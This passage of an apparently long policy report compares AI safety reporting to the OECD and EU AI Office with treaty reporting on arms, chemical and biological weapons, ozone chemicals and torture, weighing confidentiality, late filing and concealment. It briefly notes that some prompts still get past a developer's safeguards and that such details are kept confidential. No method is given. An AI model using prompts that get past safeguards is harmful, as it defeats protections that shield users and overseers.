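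The developer would have to report the test results to the EU AI Office and explain why its safeguards were good enough. Samples from the tests would let the Office's experts judge how good the tests were. If the testers had asked only simple questions, or the model had refused to answer because of how the questions were phrased, a low score would be weak evidence of safety. The experts could ask for more samples or run a harder test.

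A company gains less from a vague report when the regulator can ask follow-up questions. A company that writes "we conduct extensive testing" on the OECD's form will probably hear nothing more about it. If it writes the same thing to the AI Office, it may get a list of questions and a deadline. Most companies would rather give a fuller answer the first time, so this power could improve reports even if the Office seldom used it, provided companies believe that someone there will read them closely.

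The Office may also read a report too late to prevent harm. A company can submit its model report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version and acts in good faith. It does not need the Office's approval before releasing the model. The Office could restrict or recall the model afterwards, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

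### Should reports be confidential or public?

Supporters of confidential reports argue that companies will be more candid in them. A developer could tell the Office that a certain kind of prompt still gets past its safeguards, but publishing this would help attackers. It may also be willing to share test scores that its competitors would like to see. OECD reports exclude confidential material, so some of the most useful evidence can't appear there.

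Reporting confidentially to the EU AI Office removes only some of a company's reasons to hide bad news. The Office can order a company to change or withdraw its product, which is a stronger reason to stay silent than public embarrassment. Companies may therefore be more open with the Office about technical weaknesses than about possible breaches. Outsiders can't easily test this because the reports are confidential.

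Public reports have more readers, and some know things that a regulator does not. An employee may notice that a company has described a review that never took place. An outside tester may see that it has exaggerated the scope of a test, and a rival's engineers may recognise an implausible result. Researchers and governments outside the EU can also use public reports. An official in Kenya or Brazil has no right to see what a company told the AI Office about a model that people there use every day.

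Publicity also puts pressure on the regulator. Without it, few people outside the company could object if the AI Office accepted a weak argument for releasing a model. Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether the Office had good reasons for its decision, lacked staff, or wanted to avoid a dispute with a large company.

Details of how to defeat a safeguard should stay confidential, because one hostile reader could do more harm with them than many friendly readers could prevent. Companies have much less reason to hide which model they tested, when they tested it, who the outside testers were and whether the model crossed a risk threshold.

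When a company reports to both the OECD and the EU AI Office, the Office can also check the two accounts against each other. Ségerie and Salter present the OECD framework as a way for companies to show a wider audience the practices they have documented for the EU. If a company advertises its independent testing on the OECD's site but tells the Office that it found no qualified testers for its latest model, only the Office would see the contradiction, and it could ask the company to explain.

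The Office could publish a list of the models for which it has received a report, with the date of each report, without publishing the reports themselves. The list would reveal no trade secrets and would give the public a submission rate.

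## Why do states and companies report late, thinly or not at all?

A submission rate shows how many reports are missing but not why. Diplomats often blame reporting fatigue, a drop in the number or quality of reports that they attribute to repeated or overlapping requests. But a government may also lack the staff or knowledge to report, see nothing to gain from it, or have something to hide. The cause matters because asking fewer questions to relieve fatigue will do little for a ministry that doesn't know how to answer them.

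Each explanation should leave a different pattern in the records:

| Explanation | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Reporting fatigue | The same states report less as the years pass, especially where few officials face many requests |
| Lack of staff or knowledge | Small, poor and new members report least, and training raises the numbers |
| Lack of reward | States that know how to report stop when nobody reads the result |
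| Wish to conceal | States leave out particular facts, restrict who can read their reports or stay silent |

The AI channels are too young for such patterns, but four arms control regimes have records going back between one and four decades.

### The Arms Trade Treaty's newer members

Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the international trade in conventional weapons, must submit an initial report on their laws and controls, and then a report by 31 May every year on the weapons they exported and imported. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) gives the treaty secretariat's reporting figures as of 27 August 2026. The treaty has 118 parties, but a few joined too recently for a report to be due, so reporting rates are calculated out of slightly fewer than 118.

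| Measure | Number | Divisor | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reports received | 94 | 116 due | 81% |
| Initial reports kept from the public | 23 | 94 received | 24% |
| Annual reports for 2025 received | 70 | 115 due | 61% |
| Annual reports for 2025 received on time | about 47 | 115 due | 41% |
| Annual reports for 2025 kept from the public | about 21 | 70 received | 30% |

Nijs gives the rate for initial reports as 85%, but 94 of 116 is 81%. Nijs also put the share of 2024 reports that arrived on time at 65% in March 2026 and at 44% in August. The March figure appears to be a share of the reports received and the August figure a share of the reports due, which would explain why the rate fell by a third without any state becoming less punctual.

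States keep sending reports for years after the deadline, and late reports for older years have had more time to arrive. The fall in annual rates from 87% for 2015 to 61% for 2025 is therefore not clear evidence of fatigue. The secretariat had 64% of the 2024 reports at the first annual conference after they were due, and has 69% now. Measured at that same stage, the rate dropped from 72% for 2015 to 54% for 2017 and has since stayed between 54% and 64%.

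A change in membership explains much of the remaining decline. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) gives a separate reporting rate for the 61 parties that already owed a report for 2015. As of March 2026, 83% of them had reported for 2024, compared with 68% of all parties. This implies that about 50% of the other 52 parties had reported.

Reporting has hardly declined among the states that have been doing it longest, which suggests that repeated requests don't wear governments out. The secretariat points out that many newer parties have no established system for controlling arms transfers, which fits the explanation that they lack staff and knowledge. The comparison between older and newer parties is imperfect, because the states that joined first were probably also the keenest.

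Between March and August 2026 the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles together sent 11 overdue annual reports, one of them for 2017. The reports may well have been late because small ministries had no one to prepare them until then. Governments with arms deals to hide would be unlikely to send their overdue reports at all.

### Biological weapons reports increased

Reporting fatigue explains the record of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) even less well. The convention has no inspectors. Instead, its parties have exchanged annual reports since 1987, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as laboratories, defence research, disease outbreaks and national laws. No more than half of the parties filed one in any year before 2021, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024).

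Participation has since reached record levels. The head of the convention's support unit told a meeting in August 2025 that 113 parties, about 60%, had reported in 2024. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript of that meeting, also records that the number of parties that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had filed that year's report, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

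The parties last changed the forms substantially in 1991, so reporting had not become much easier, but they did get more help with it. From 2022 the support unit ran 55 training activities for 1,888 people from 145 parties. Nine states sent their first report in the first seven and a half months of 2025, compared with one in the whole of 2020. Fatigue alone would not produce such a rise. The training may have helped, but the unit trained states that asked for it, and some of them may have been about to report anyway.

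A survey of about 60 officials at a workshop in Geneva in 2024 also suggests that knowledge of how to report is scarce. These officials prepare their countries' reports, yet 49% said they needed guidance or significant assistance, and 42% had been involved for only one or two years. A state can lose this knowledge when an experienced official moves to another post. Other officials told the unit that they had no legal power to demand information from other ministries, a problem that training them would not fix.

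The reward for reporting is small. About half of the officials spent two weeks or more on their country's report, but only 7% regularly read other countries' reports, and 59% hardly ever or never did. This could help explain why some 40% of parties still don't file. It explains the recent increase in filing less well, unless reports used to have even fewer readers.

### Do small states suffer from fatigue?

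Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and experts about the biological weapons reports, and several described reporting fatigue. They said that one small group of officials often has to answer for several overlapping exercises, particularly in states with small disarmament delegations. Their examples were national reports on resolution 1540 and two kinds of health security assessment. A government lists its laws on biological weapons for the 1540 Committee, for instance, and again on a BWC form.

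The interviews were not for attribution, so readers can't tell how many of these complaints came from small states themselves. Of the 23 interviews with national delegations, 17 were with states that reported regularly and only two with states that had reported rarely or never. The study therefore provides little evidence about the governments that may have found reporting too burdensome.

In a small ministry, it is also hard to tell reporting fatigue from a shortage of staff. Three overlapping reports would be a minor nuisance to a department of 20 people but could take one official much of the year. Hiring a second official would help, and so would letting the first write the list of laws once and send it to every international body that asks for it.

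The UN Register of Conventional Arms better supports the idea that overlap reduces reporting. Since the General Assembly set it up in 1991, governments have reported voluntarily on their transfers of tanks, warships, missiles and other major weapons. More than 175 states have reported at least once, but only 46 did so in 2017 and 69 (36% of UN members) in 2024, according to UNODA's *Government officials from over 30 countries join workshops* (2025). Most governments have therefore reported before and now choose not to, or no longer know how.

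Participation in the Register reached its low point in 2017, soon after parties to the Arms Trade Treaty began sending similar figures to that treaty's secretariat, also due by 31 May. Some governments may have dropped the voluntary report because of this overlap, though participation could already have been falling for other reasons. States could also have stopped reporting because it brought them no reward, since a state loses nothing by leaving the Register.

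### Late declarations on chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention legally requires states to declare their activities, and inspectors use the declarations to choose and check plants, but some states still file late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), from the organisation that runs the convention, lists 101 states that eventually declared their activities for 2024, of which 76 (75%) met the deadline of 31 March 2025. The true rate may be lower, because the list leaves out any state that should have filed but never did. For 2025, 72 states filed on time.

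Seven of the 21 late states with activities to declare, including Belgium, Ireland and Singapore, were late by only eight days or less. Kuwait took almost a year. Luxembourg, which had nothing to declare, filed nearly eight months late. It is one of the richest countries in the world and had no chemical plants to conceal, so the most likely explanation is that nobody there treated the form as urgent.

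The states with the most to declare were seldom late. China, France, Germany, Japan and the United States all met the deadline, although they had to complete nearly every category. Another declaration covers activities planned for the coming year and applies mainly to states with plants that handle the more closely controlled chemicals. Only two of the 41 states that submitted it for 2026 were late. These governments have the staff to report and, because of their factories, a reason to keep records all year. Frequent reporting seems to become routine under these conditions.

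The OPCW's member states agreed in 2007 that any government expecting to report late should say so in advance. By the 2026 deadline, three had done so: Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore. An early warning distinguishes a government that is struggling to report from one that is ignoring the request. The OECD could ask the same of companies that pledge to report.

### Concealment is hard to see in the numbers

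A government with a secret programme can file on time and leave the programme out, so submission rates are a poor guide to concealment. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that states are unlikely to volunteer anything incriminating, or anything outsiders couldn't find elsewhere. They also said some omissions are innocent and result from translation or from different ideas of what counts as defence research. Readers of a report usually can't tell deliberate omissions from innocent ones, and the convention has no procedure for asking about them.

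Some states file reports but restrict who can read them. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty kept 8% of their annual reports for 2015 from the public and 35% of those for 2020, and the share has since levelled off at about 30%. The number of parties owing a report has almost doubled since 2015, yet the public can read only about 50 reports for 2025, roughly as many as for 2015. In 2025, 65% of parties restricted access to their biological weapons reports.

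Other parties to the treaty can still read restricted reports. A government that restricts its report hides its arms deals or laboratories only from journalists, researchers and states outside the treaty, perhaps for commercial or security reasons. But the restriction excludes the readers with the most time to look for mistakes.

### What a HAIP report costs a company

On its pilot page for version 2.0, the OECD estimated that the HAIP questionnaire takes about three to four hours, "depending on the availability of information and internal coordination". That is six to eight minutes for each of the final form's 31 numbered questions. Salesforce, an American software company, filed a first report of 34 pages, according to Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026), which would work out to about seven minutes a page if the report had taken four hours.

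The OECD's time estimate is plausible for a company that only has to enter answers it has already agreed. The companies that spoke to Ema and colleagues described a larger job, especially those that could not just rearrange what they had already published. Several Japanese companies said that explaining the exercise to the relevant departments and coordinating their answers was a significant challenge. The researchers did not record hours, so nobody can calculate how far off the OECD's figure was. Many officials spend two weeks or more on a biological weapons report, which may be a better guide for a company starting from nothing.

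Reporting is also harder for small companies than for large ones. A large developer already has safety policies, lawyers and a communications team. Bogen and colleagues heard that small companies may lack the staff and policy knowledge to work out what to include. Many also build on another company's model and can't see how it was trained or tested. They may spend hours emailing about a question on training data and still have to answer "not applicable".

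### Why invited organisations stayed out

Nine of the 17 members of the OECD's task force, as listed by Ema and colleagues, are missing from the OECD's list of 2025 reports. These organisations helped to write the questions, so neither ignorance nor confusion about the questions can explain why they did not file.

Three of the nine had little AI business of their own to describe: DFKI, a German research centre; LNE, a French testing laboratory; and SaferAI, a French non-profit. The other six, Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenText, all build or sell AI systems. A shortage of staff is an unlikely explanation for Meta, which is much larger than Mistral AI and iGenius.

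The remaining possible explanations are that companies gain too little from reporting or want to avoid exposure. Bogen and colleagues found reasons to suspect both, though they did not attribute either motive to particular companies. Outsiders struggled to tell strong practices from weak ones in the first reports, so a careful company could expect little credit for filing. Companies also may not want reports to be easier to compare if this would expose gaps in their own work. Participants who opposed a ranking argued that it "could penalise honesty", according to a summary on the OECD's website. A company that admitted a weakness could indeed rank below one that left it out.

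A company capable of reporting may stay silent because it sees no benefit or because it has something to hide, and its silence alone does not show which. Its response to a change in incentives might. If large customers began to ask for HAIP reports, a company that had merely seen no benefit would probably file a reasonable one, while a company with something to hide would be more likely to file nothing or send pages of generalities.

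### The companies' case for reporting

Companies that report do name benefits. Ema and colleagues found that they wrote for five audiences: international bodies, national policymakers, business customers, the public and their own employees. Some hoped to influence future regulation, and others wanted to save time when customers asked about safety. Many also valued the clearer responsibilities and better coordination that participants had described to the OECD, even when they wrote for outsiders.

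In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), Salesforce's Paula Goldman argues that governments are producing a patchwork of rules that define risk and transparency differently, and that companies need a common framework and language. A common framework is commercially attractive to a company that sells in dozens of countries, but a firm with customers only in Japan would gain much less from it.

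The internal benefits are probably real, but they are a weak reason to keep publishing, because a company could hold the same meetings, settle the same responsibilities and keep the result private. The benefits are also likely to be greatest the first time, when departments discover that nobody is responsible for a particular risk. By the third report, they should already know about such gaps. About two-thirds of the first HAIP reporters have filed again, so most evidently still saw some value in a second round.

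### Which remedies have worked?

Training has the best record, because the rise in biological weapons reports coincided with a large training programme. It works less well when most of the states attending already report. Officials from more than 30 states came to the UN's workshops on the arms register in May 2025, but only one of those states had never reported and nine had missed six or more rounds, while most of the others had reported more recently. The OECD would likewise gain more from helping companies that have pledged to report but haven't filed than from holding another event for Microsoft and Google.

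Letting governments use one report for two bodies also looks promising. Arms Trade Treaty parties can allow the secretariat to forward their annual report to the UN Register. They allowed this for 39% of the reports for 2021 and 59% of those for 2025, which probably explains some of the Register's recovery. The arrangement works because both bodies ask for nearly the same information, a count of weapons that crossed a border in a calendar year. A company that reports to both the OECD and the EU AI Office could reuse only parts of its answers.

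Reusing a report makes it harder to check. If a government sends one document to both bodies, nobody can compare two separate accounts, and any error will appear twice, so it will look confirmed.

Forms that a secretariat has already filled in are popular with officials and save work for governments that have decided to report, but they do little to persuade other governments to report. When the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat asked states what would make them use its online form, at least half of the 20 that replied chose fields filled in from their previous report. Many governments already start their biological weapons report from last year's copy. But very few states have sent the 1540 Committee updates recently, even though its experts draft each state's matrix.

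Copied answers also become outdated. An official who is short of time may approve last year's text without asking the laboratories whether anything has changed, and readers can't tell whether anyone checked. The OECD could reduce this problem by showing when a company last confirmed each answer.

Better software has made little difference so far. Governments used the Arms Trade Treaty's online tool for only 8% of annual reports for 2024, and told the secretariat they would rather edit a Word or PDF file. Of the 102 biological weapons reports received by mid-August 2025, 30 came through the new online platform and most of the rest by email.

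### Easier reports can say less

Shortening the report would probably lead more states and companies to submit one, but it would also change what a submission rate means. Japan led a proposal for states to begin their biological weapons reporting with a single form and add others in later years. A state that sent only a list of its laws would then count the same in the submission rate as one that also described its defence laboratories. For AI reporting, Bogen and colleagues suggest a "HAIP-lite" for organisations that would struggle with the full questionnaire.

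There are good reasons to accept partial reports, since the first report takes the most work and even a partial one gives readers something to ask about. But the short version could become permanent, particularly for organisations that could manage the long one. Bogen and colleagues therefore propose a separate form, which would leave expectations for the main framework unchanged. The OECD could limit the short form to small companies, or to a company's first year of reporting, and count the two kinds of report separately.

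The officials and experts who spoke to Shearer and colleagues repeatedly warned that adding questions, or any other extra work, could reduce participation, even if it made the reports more useful. Some suggested dropping questions whose answers are now easy to find, such as lists of scientific publications, and asking about research programmes instead. This would improve the reports without lengthening them, but governments have to agree on what to drop. They were still negotiating over the forms in 2026, according to CBW Events, which publishes accounts of the convention's meetings.

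Rewards could give companies a reason to write longer reports. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large companies treat a meaningful HAIP report as a positive factor when they buy AI systems, choose partners or award funding. One company told the Tokyo researchers that recognition from shareholders and institutional investors would be a strong motive. These ideas are untested for HAIP, and the result would depend on what the buyer rewarded. If a health ministry gave credit to any supplier with a report on the OECD's site, suppliers would file the shortest report that qualified. The ministry could instead give credit only to reports that named the model and the outside testers, but its staff would then have to read the reports to check.

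Having readers may itself reward states and companies for reporting. In the Geneva survey, 77% of the officials saw value in discussing biological weapons reports together, although few of them regularly read one. The OECD could try this at little expense by inviting a few companies each year to answer customers' and researchers' questions about their reports. Companies with thin reports might decline, but the others would have a reason to write reports they could defend.

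## When have states' own reports exposed a treaty breach?

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, governments regularly report figures that show they exceeded their limits. By contrast, the Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria had secret weapons programmes and left their breaches out of the declarations they sent to international bodies. Those breaches became known only through defectors, inspectors or a change of government. A report that admits no breach is therefore weak evidence of compliance, unless a government in breach would have had trouble filing the same report.

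### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 1,000 governments report on a treaty and 200 of them are in breach. Suppose also that 95% of the governments in breach and 99% of the compliant ones file a "clean" report, meaning one that contains nothing pointing to a breach. The other 1% of compliant governments appear to be in breach because of a mistake, such as counting a shipment twice. These numbers are invented for illustration.

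| | Clean report | Report pointing to a breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Compliant | 792 | 8 | 800 |
| Total | 982 | 18 | 1,000 |

Of the 982 governments with clean reports, 190 are in breach:

(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.190 ÷ 0.982 ≈ 19%

If a reader puts the chance of a breach at 20% before reading a government's report, a report that discloses no breach lowers that estimate by less than one percentage point.

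Now suppose that outside checks cut the share of violators with a clean report from 95% to 50%. Inspectors catch some of them, and others own up because they expect inspectors to catch them. The calculation becomes:

(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.100 ÷ 0.892 ≈ 11%

A clean report now nearly halves the estimated chance of a breach. Compliant governments have done nothing differently, so the improvement comes entirely from checks that make it harder for violators to get away with false clean reports. Without those checks, someone who initially thought half of the governments were in breach would still think so of 49% of those with clean reports.

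Admissions are much more informative. In the first example, 18 governments submit reports that point to a breach, and 10 of them (56%) really are in breach. The other eight have made mistakes, so admissions need checking too.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then expanded the work the convention bans. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US House of Representatives, describes a network of 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme employed at least 25,000 people at its peak.

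Soviet officials took part in the convention's annual exchange of reports from 1987 without disclosing any of this. They had also blamed contaminated meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused it, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group.

The best evidence came from people who had worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and in May 1990 the United States and Britain privately confronted the Soviet government. Biopreparat, the organisation under suspicion, helped to write the Soviet reply. Ken Alibek, one of its senior officials, later recalled taking the text to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true. Soviet diplomats who disbelieved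 the reply could do little to correct it.

In 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention added a form on past weapons programmes to their annual reports. Russia used the form in 1992 to declare an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March 1992. The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported that Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, had admitted to a programme with the same dates, after earlier Russian denials.

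Russia's 1992 declaration is a rare case of a state reporting its own breach of an arms control treaty. But it confirmed what defectors had already told Western governments, and a new leadership was blaming an old one. It also may not have been fully accurate. Berdennikov said that a presidential decree had ended the biological weapons work in March, but Yeltsin signed the decree on 11 April. The encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* quotes historians who conclude that officials did not obey the decree.

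### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq declared nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but its reports before 1991 covered only part of its nuclear programme. The agency's inspectors regularly visited the declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material where Iraq had said it would be. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, using equipment and sites that it had not declared.

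After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything and gave inspectors much wider access. In April, Iraq replied that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons beyond what the agency already knew about. In late June, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying calutrons, large magnetic devices for separating uranium isotopes, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to secret enrichment work in early July. In September, inspectors found documents in Baghdad describing a programme to design a bomb.

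The agency had mainly been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, meaning that the listed items existed in the stated amounts. It had much less power to check whether the declarations were complete. A government can pass the check for correctness every year by declaring only what it is willing to show. The agency's members responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared activities.

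### Syria's amended declaration

Syria's declaration on chemical weapons received far more scrutiny than any Soviet report on biology, yet inspectors found some of what it had left out only after more than 12 years and a change of government. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed many civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus. OPCW (2023), a paper from the convention's inspectorate, records that Syria asked for and received help with its declaration, which it filed on 23 October. It declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

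Syria's declaration allowed inspectors to verify the destruction of all the declared chemicals it had sent abroad and all 27 declared production facilities. They could not confirm that Syria had declared everything, and in April 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to examine the gaps.

According to OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*, the team held more than 150 technical meetings and 70 interviews, visited sites more than 40 times, collected more than 160 samples and obtained more than 100 documents. Under this scrutiny, Syria acknowledged another production facility, four more research sites, research on five undeclared warfare agents and several thousand undeclared munitions.

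Some of the contradictions came from Syria's own records, which showed larger production of some chemicals than the government had declared, according to Al-Bab (2020), a website on Arab politics. At one point officials said they had used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of sulfur mustard for research. Inspectors found this hard to believe, because research needs only small amounts. They would have found a declaration without tonnages much harder to challenge.

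Syria amended its declaration 20 times under President Bashar al-Assad without satisfying the OPCW, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). An outsider could not have told from the number of amendments alone whether the government was unusually conscientious or was admitting only what inspectors could already prove. The samples and site visits pointed to the latter.

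Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors access and documents. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised since 2014 were still unresolved in late May 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations, but information available to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme. At several undeclared sites, inspectors had just found dozens of munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

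Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By then the new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In August inspectors verified that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

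The new government also volunteered, in one of its monthly reports to the OPCW, that the army was investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. The government can blame most of what inspectors find on Assad, and it wants other countries to lift sanctions. An analyst quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* argues that disclosure is advancing because it now serves Syria's interests, "not because outside enforcement finally worked".

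The OPCW's inspectors deserve some credit. They did not get Assad's government to tell the truth, but they refused for more than a decade to certify its chemical weapons declaration as complete. Governments that relied on the OPCW's assessment were therefore warned, even though nobody could tell them where the missing weapons were.

### Governments that report their own excess

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of certain chemicals each party may produce and consume. Consumption is broadly production plus imports minus exports, and each party must report these figures every year. The treaty's secretariat compares them with the limits and refers any unexplained excess to a committee of ten parties.

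The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes several cases that began with a government's own data. They concern HCFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and HFCs, which replaced them but warm the climate.

| Party and chemical | Reported consumption | Limit | Excess | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
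| Israel, HCFCs, 2024 | 4.33 tonnes | 1.60 tonnes | 171% | Within its limit in 2025 |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, HFCs, 2024 | 45,975 tonnes | 25,280 tonnes | 82% | Within its limit in 2025; plan to stay within it from 2027 |
| Zambia, HFCs | 857,857 tonnes | 699,513 tonnes | 23% | Corrected its data; no further action |
| Tajikistan, HFCs, 2023 | 457,613 tonnes | 424,270 tonnes | 8% | Over its limit again in 2024; no plan yet |

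HCFC figures are weighted by the damage the chemicals do to the ozone layer, and HFC figures by their warming effect compared with carbon dioxide.

Israel referred itself to the committee. It explained that a wartime emergency order had lifted import limits for defence and medical uses, so the excess resulted from a deliberate government decision. Saint Vincent fell out of compliance because demand for cooling grew, largely from tourism. It first proposed to return to compliance by 2035, which the parties rejected as too slow, and then offered 2027.

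Zambia may not have exceeded its limit, because officials had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and again as their ingredients. Such mistakes are common. After the secretariat identified possible breaches for 2024, six parties cleared themselves by correcting their data and two by revising the baselines used to calculate their limits. Zambia checked its new figures against customs and statistical records, which are better evidence than an official's recollection but are still the government's own.

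Under the treaty, some evidence about each government's trade comes from other governments. If a government leaves a shipment out of its report, its trading partner may still have recorded it. Exporters named the destination countries for 99% of the exports they reported for 2024, and importers named the source countries for 72% of imports. The secretariat also asks parties about cells they leave blank. All eight parties that left cells blank in their 2024 data forms replied that they meant zero. The 1540 Committee cannot learn this from the blank fields in its matrices.

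Failing to report is itself a breach of the Protocol. In a 2025 decision published by UNEP, the parties found Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe in noncompliance for not sending their 2024 data on time. All except Armenia have since sent it, and their figures were within the limits.

Developing countries that report exceeding a limit can usually expect help. UN agencies work with them on plans to return to compliance, as UNEP did on Saint Vincent's revised plan. A fund set up under the treaty also pays for projects, and its executive committee approved more than $111 million for them at one recent meeting.

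North Korea is the main exception. It reported more HCFC production and consumption than its agreed plan allowed in 2021, 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the other parties suspended trade in HCFCs with it, the first time they had used a penalty of this kind. North Korea said its plan had depended on equipment and technology that it never received. It blamed UN sanctions, which did lead UN agencies to stop their projects there.

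These cases show that governments sometimes report a breach when they could have sent a lower number. How often governments underreport can't be determined from these cases, because the secretariat's comparison finds only the excesses that governments report.

### CFC-11 and the air above the factories

In one well-known case, the reported production of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, was far too low. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end nearly all production by 2010, and they reported that they had. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration published measurements in *Nature* showing that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling more slowly than it should have been. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

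In 2019 a second team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. Campaigners had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and later measurements showed that global emissions had fallen sharply.

China's national government may have reported false figures without knowing it, because factories that made the gas illegally had good reason to hide it from officials. If so, a better questionnaire or a promise not to punish honest answers would have done little to correct the reports, since the officials did not have the true figures.

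Atmospheric monitoring worked well for CFC-11 because the gas lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so a factory owner can't hide emissions from distant instruments. But the first measurements showed only that emissions had risen somewhere. The second team could identify a region because it had stations downwind. Much of the world has no such stations. The Protocol's fund has since set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and $1.8 million to support three planned stations.

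Researchers and campaigners have found other discrepancies. According to NRDC, an American environmental group, the parties in 2024 encouraged relevant countries to investigate why emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, were higher than reported. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) added up only developing countries' own HCFC figures and found that production had exceeded consumption every year since 2014. The total gap was 19,976 tonnes (weighted by ozone damage), more than one and a half times those countries' latest annual consumption.

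Legal exports outside the group could explain some of that gap, so it does not prove a breach, but it gives investigators a specific reason to ask where the chemicals went. The campaigners could find the gap only because governments had spent 11 years reporting numbers in a common unit, rather than describing their refrigerant policies in writing.

### Can reporting reduce torture without catching anyone?

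Even an evasive report may lead to better conduct if it gives others a chance to ask questions. The best evidence comes from the UN Convention against Torture, under which states report every four years to a committee of independent experts. The experts question officials in public and then publish recommendations. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) examined whether states that went through more of these reviews treated people better afterwards, using data on 154 parties between 1988 and 2014.

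They measured conduct with a score that other researchers had built from several sources on abuses such as torture, killings and disappearances. One unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary across countries and years. The score does not depend on a government's own account, so a state could not raise it just by writing a better report.

Richer or more democratic states might be both readier to report and less likely to torture, so a simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed states would be misleading. Creamer and Simmons therefore estimated how likely each state was to undergo a review in a given year, based on its wealth, population, institutions, past human rights record and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to states that underwent a review when it was unlikely, or did not undergo one when it was likely. This made the reviewed and unreviewed states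 more alike on the measured characteristics.

A single review had an estimated effect of 0.150 units two years later, barely distinguishable from zero. But each additional review in a state's history was associated with an improvement of about 0.235 units. That estimated effect is modest, but large enough to matter to people in custody. Argentina's score rose by a similar amount, 0.267, between 2004 and 2005, when a new president removed authoritarian commanders from the army and police.

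Reviews seem to work partly by giving a government's critics information they can use. Between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five alternative accounts, known as shadow reports, for each state report. After Ecuador reported in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in detention that did not match the government's account, and the committee raised the discrepancy in its conclusions.

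In 2009, the committee recommended that Chile's law define torture as the convention does. President Michelle Bachelet proposed a bill that year, but it failed. A group of legislators tried again in 2014, citing the recommendation, and Chile passed a law in 2016. Legislators dropped an article that would have barred amnesties and time limits for torture cases. The reviews helped keep attention on the issue for seven years, but the committee did not get everything it wanted.

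The main objection is that governments willing to report may already be planning to improve. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), supports this objection by finding that reporting depends heavily on a government's commitment to human rights, its institutional capacity and what its neighbours do. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* similarly argues that the same features of a country's courts may affect both whether it joins the convention and whether it complies.

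Creamer and Simmons partly answer this objection. States that never reported started with better average scores than states that did, but the regular reporters later overtook them. So the states that chose to report were not simply those that already performed well. This does not rule out the objection, though, because a reforming government could take office in a state with a poor record and both start reporting and improve its scores.

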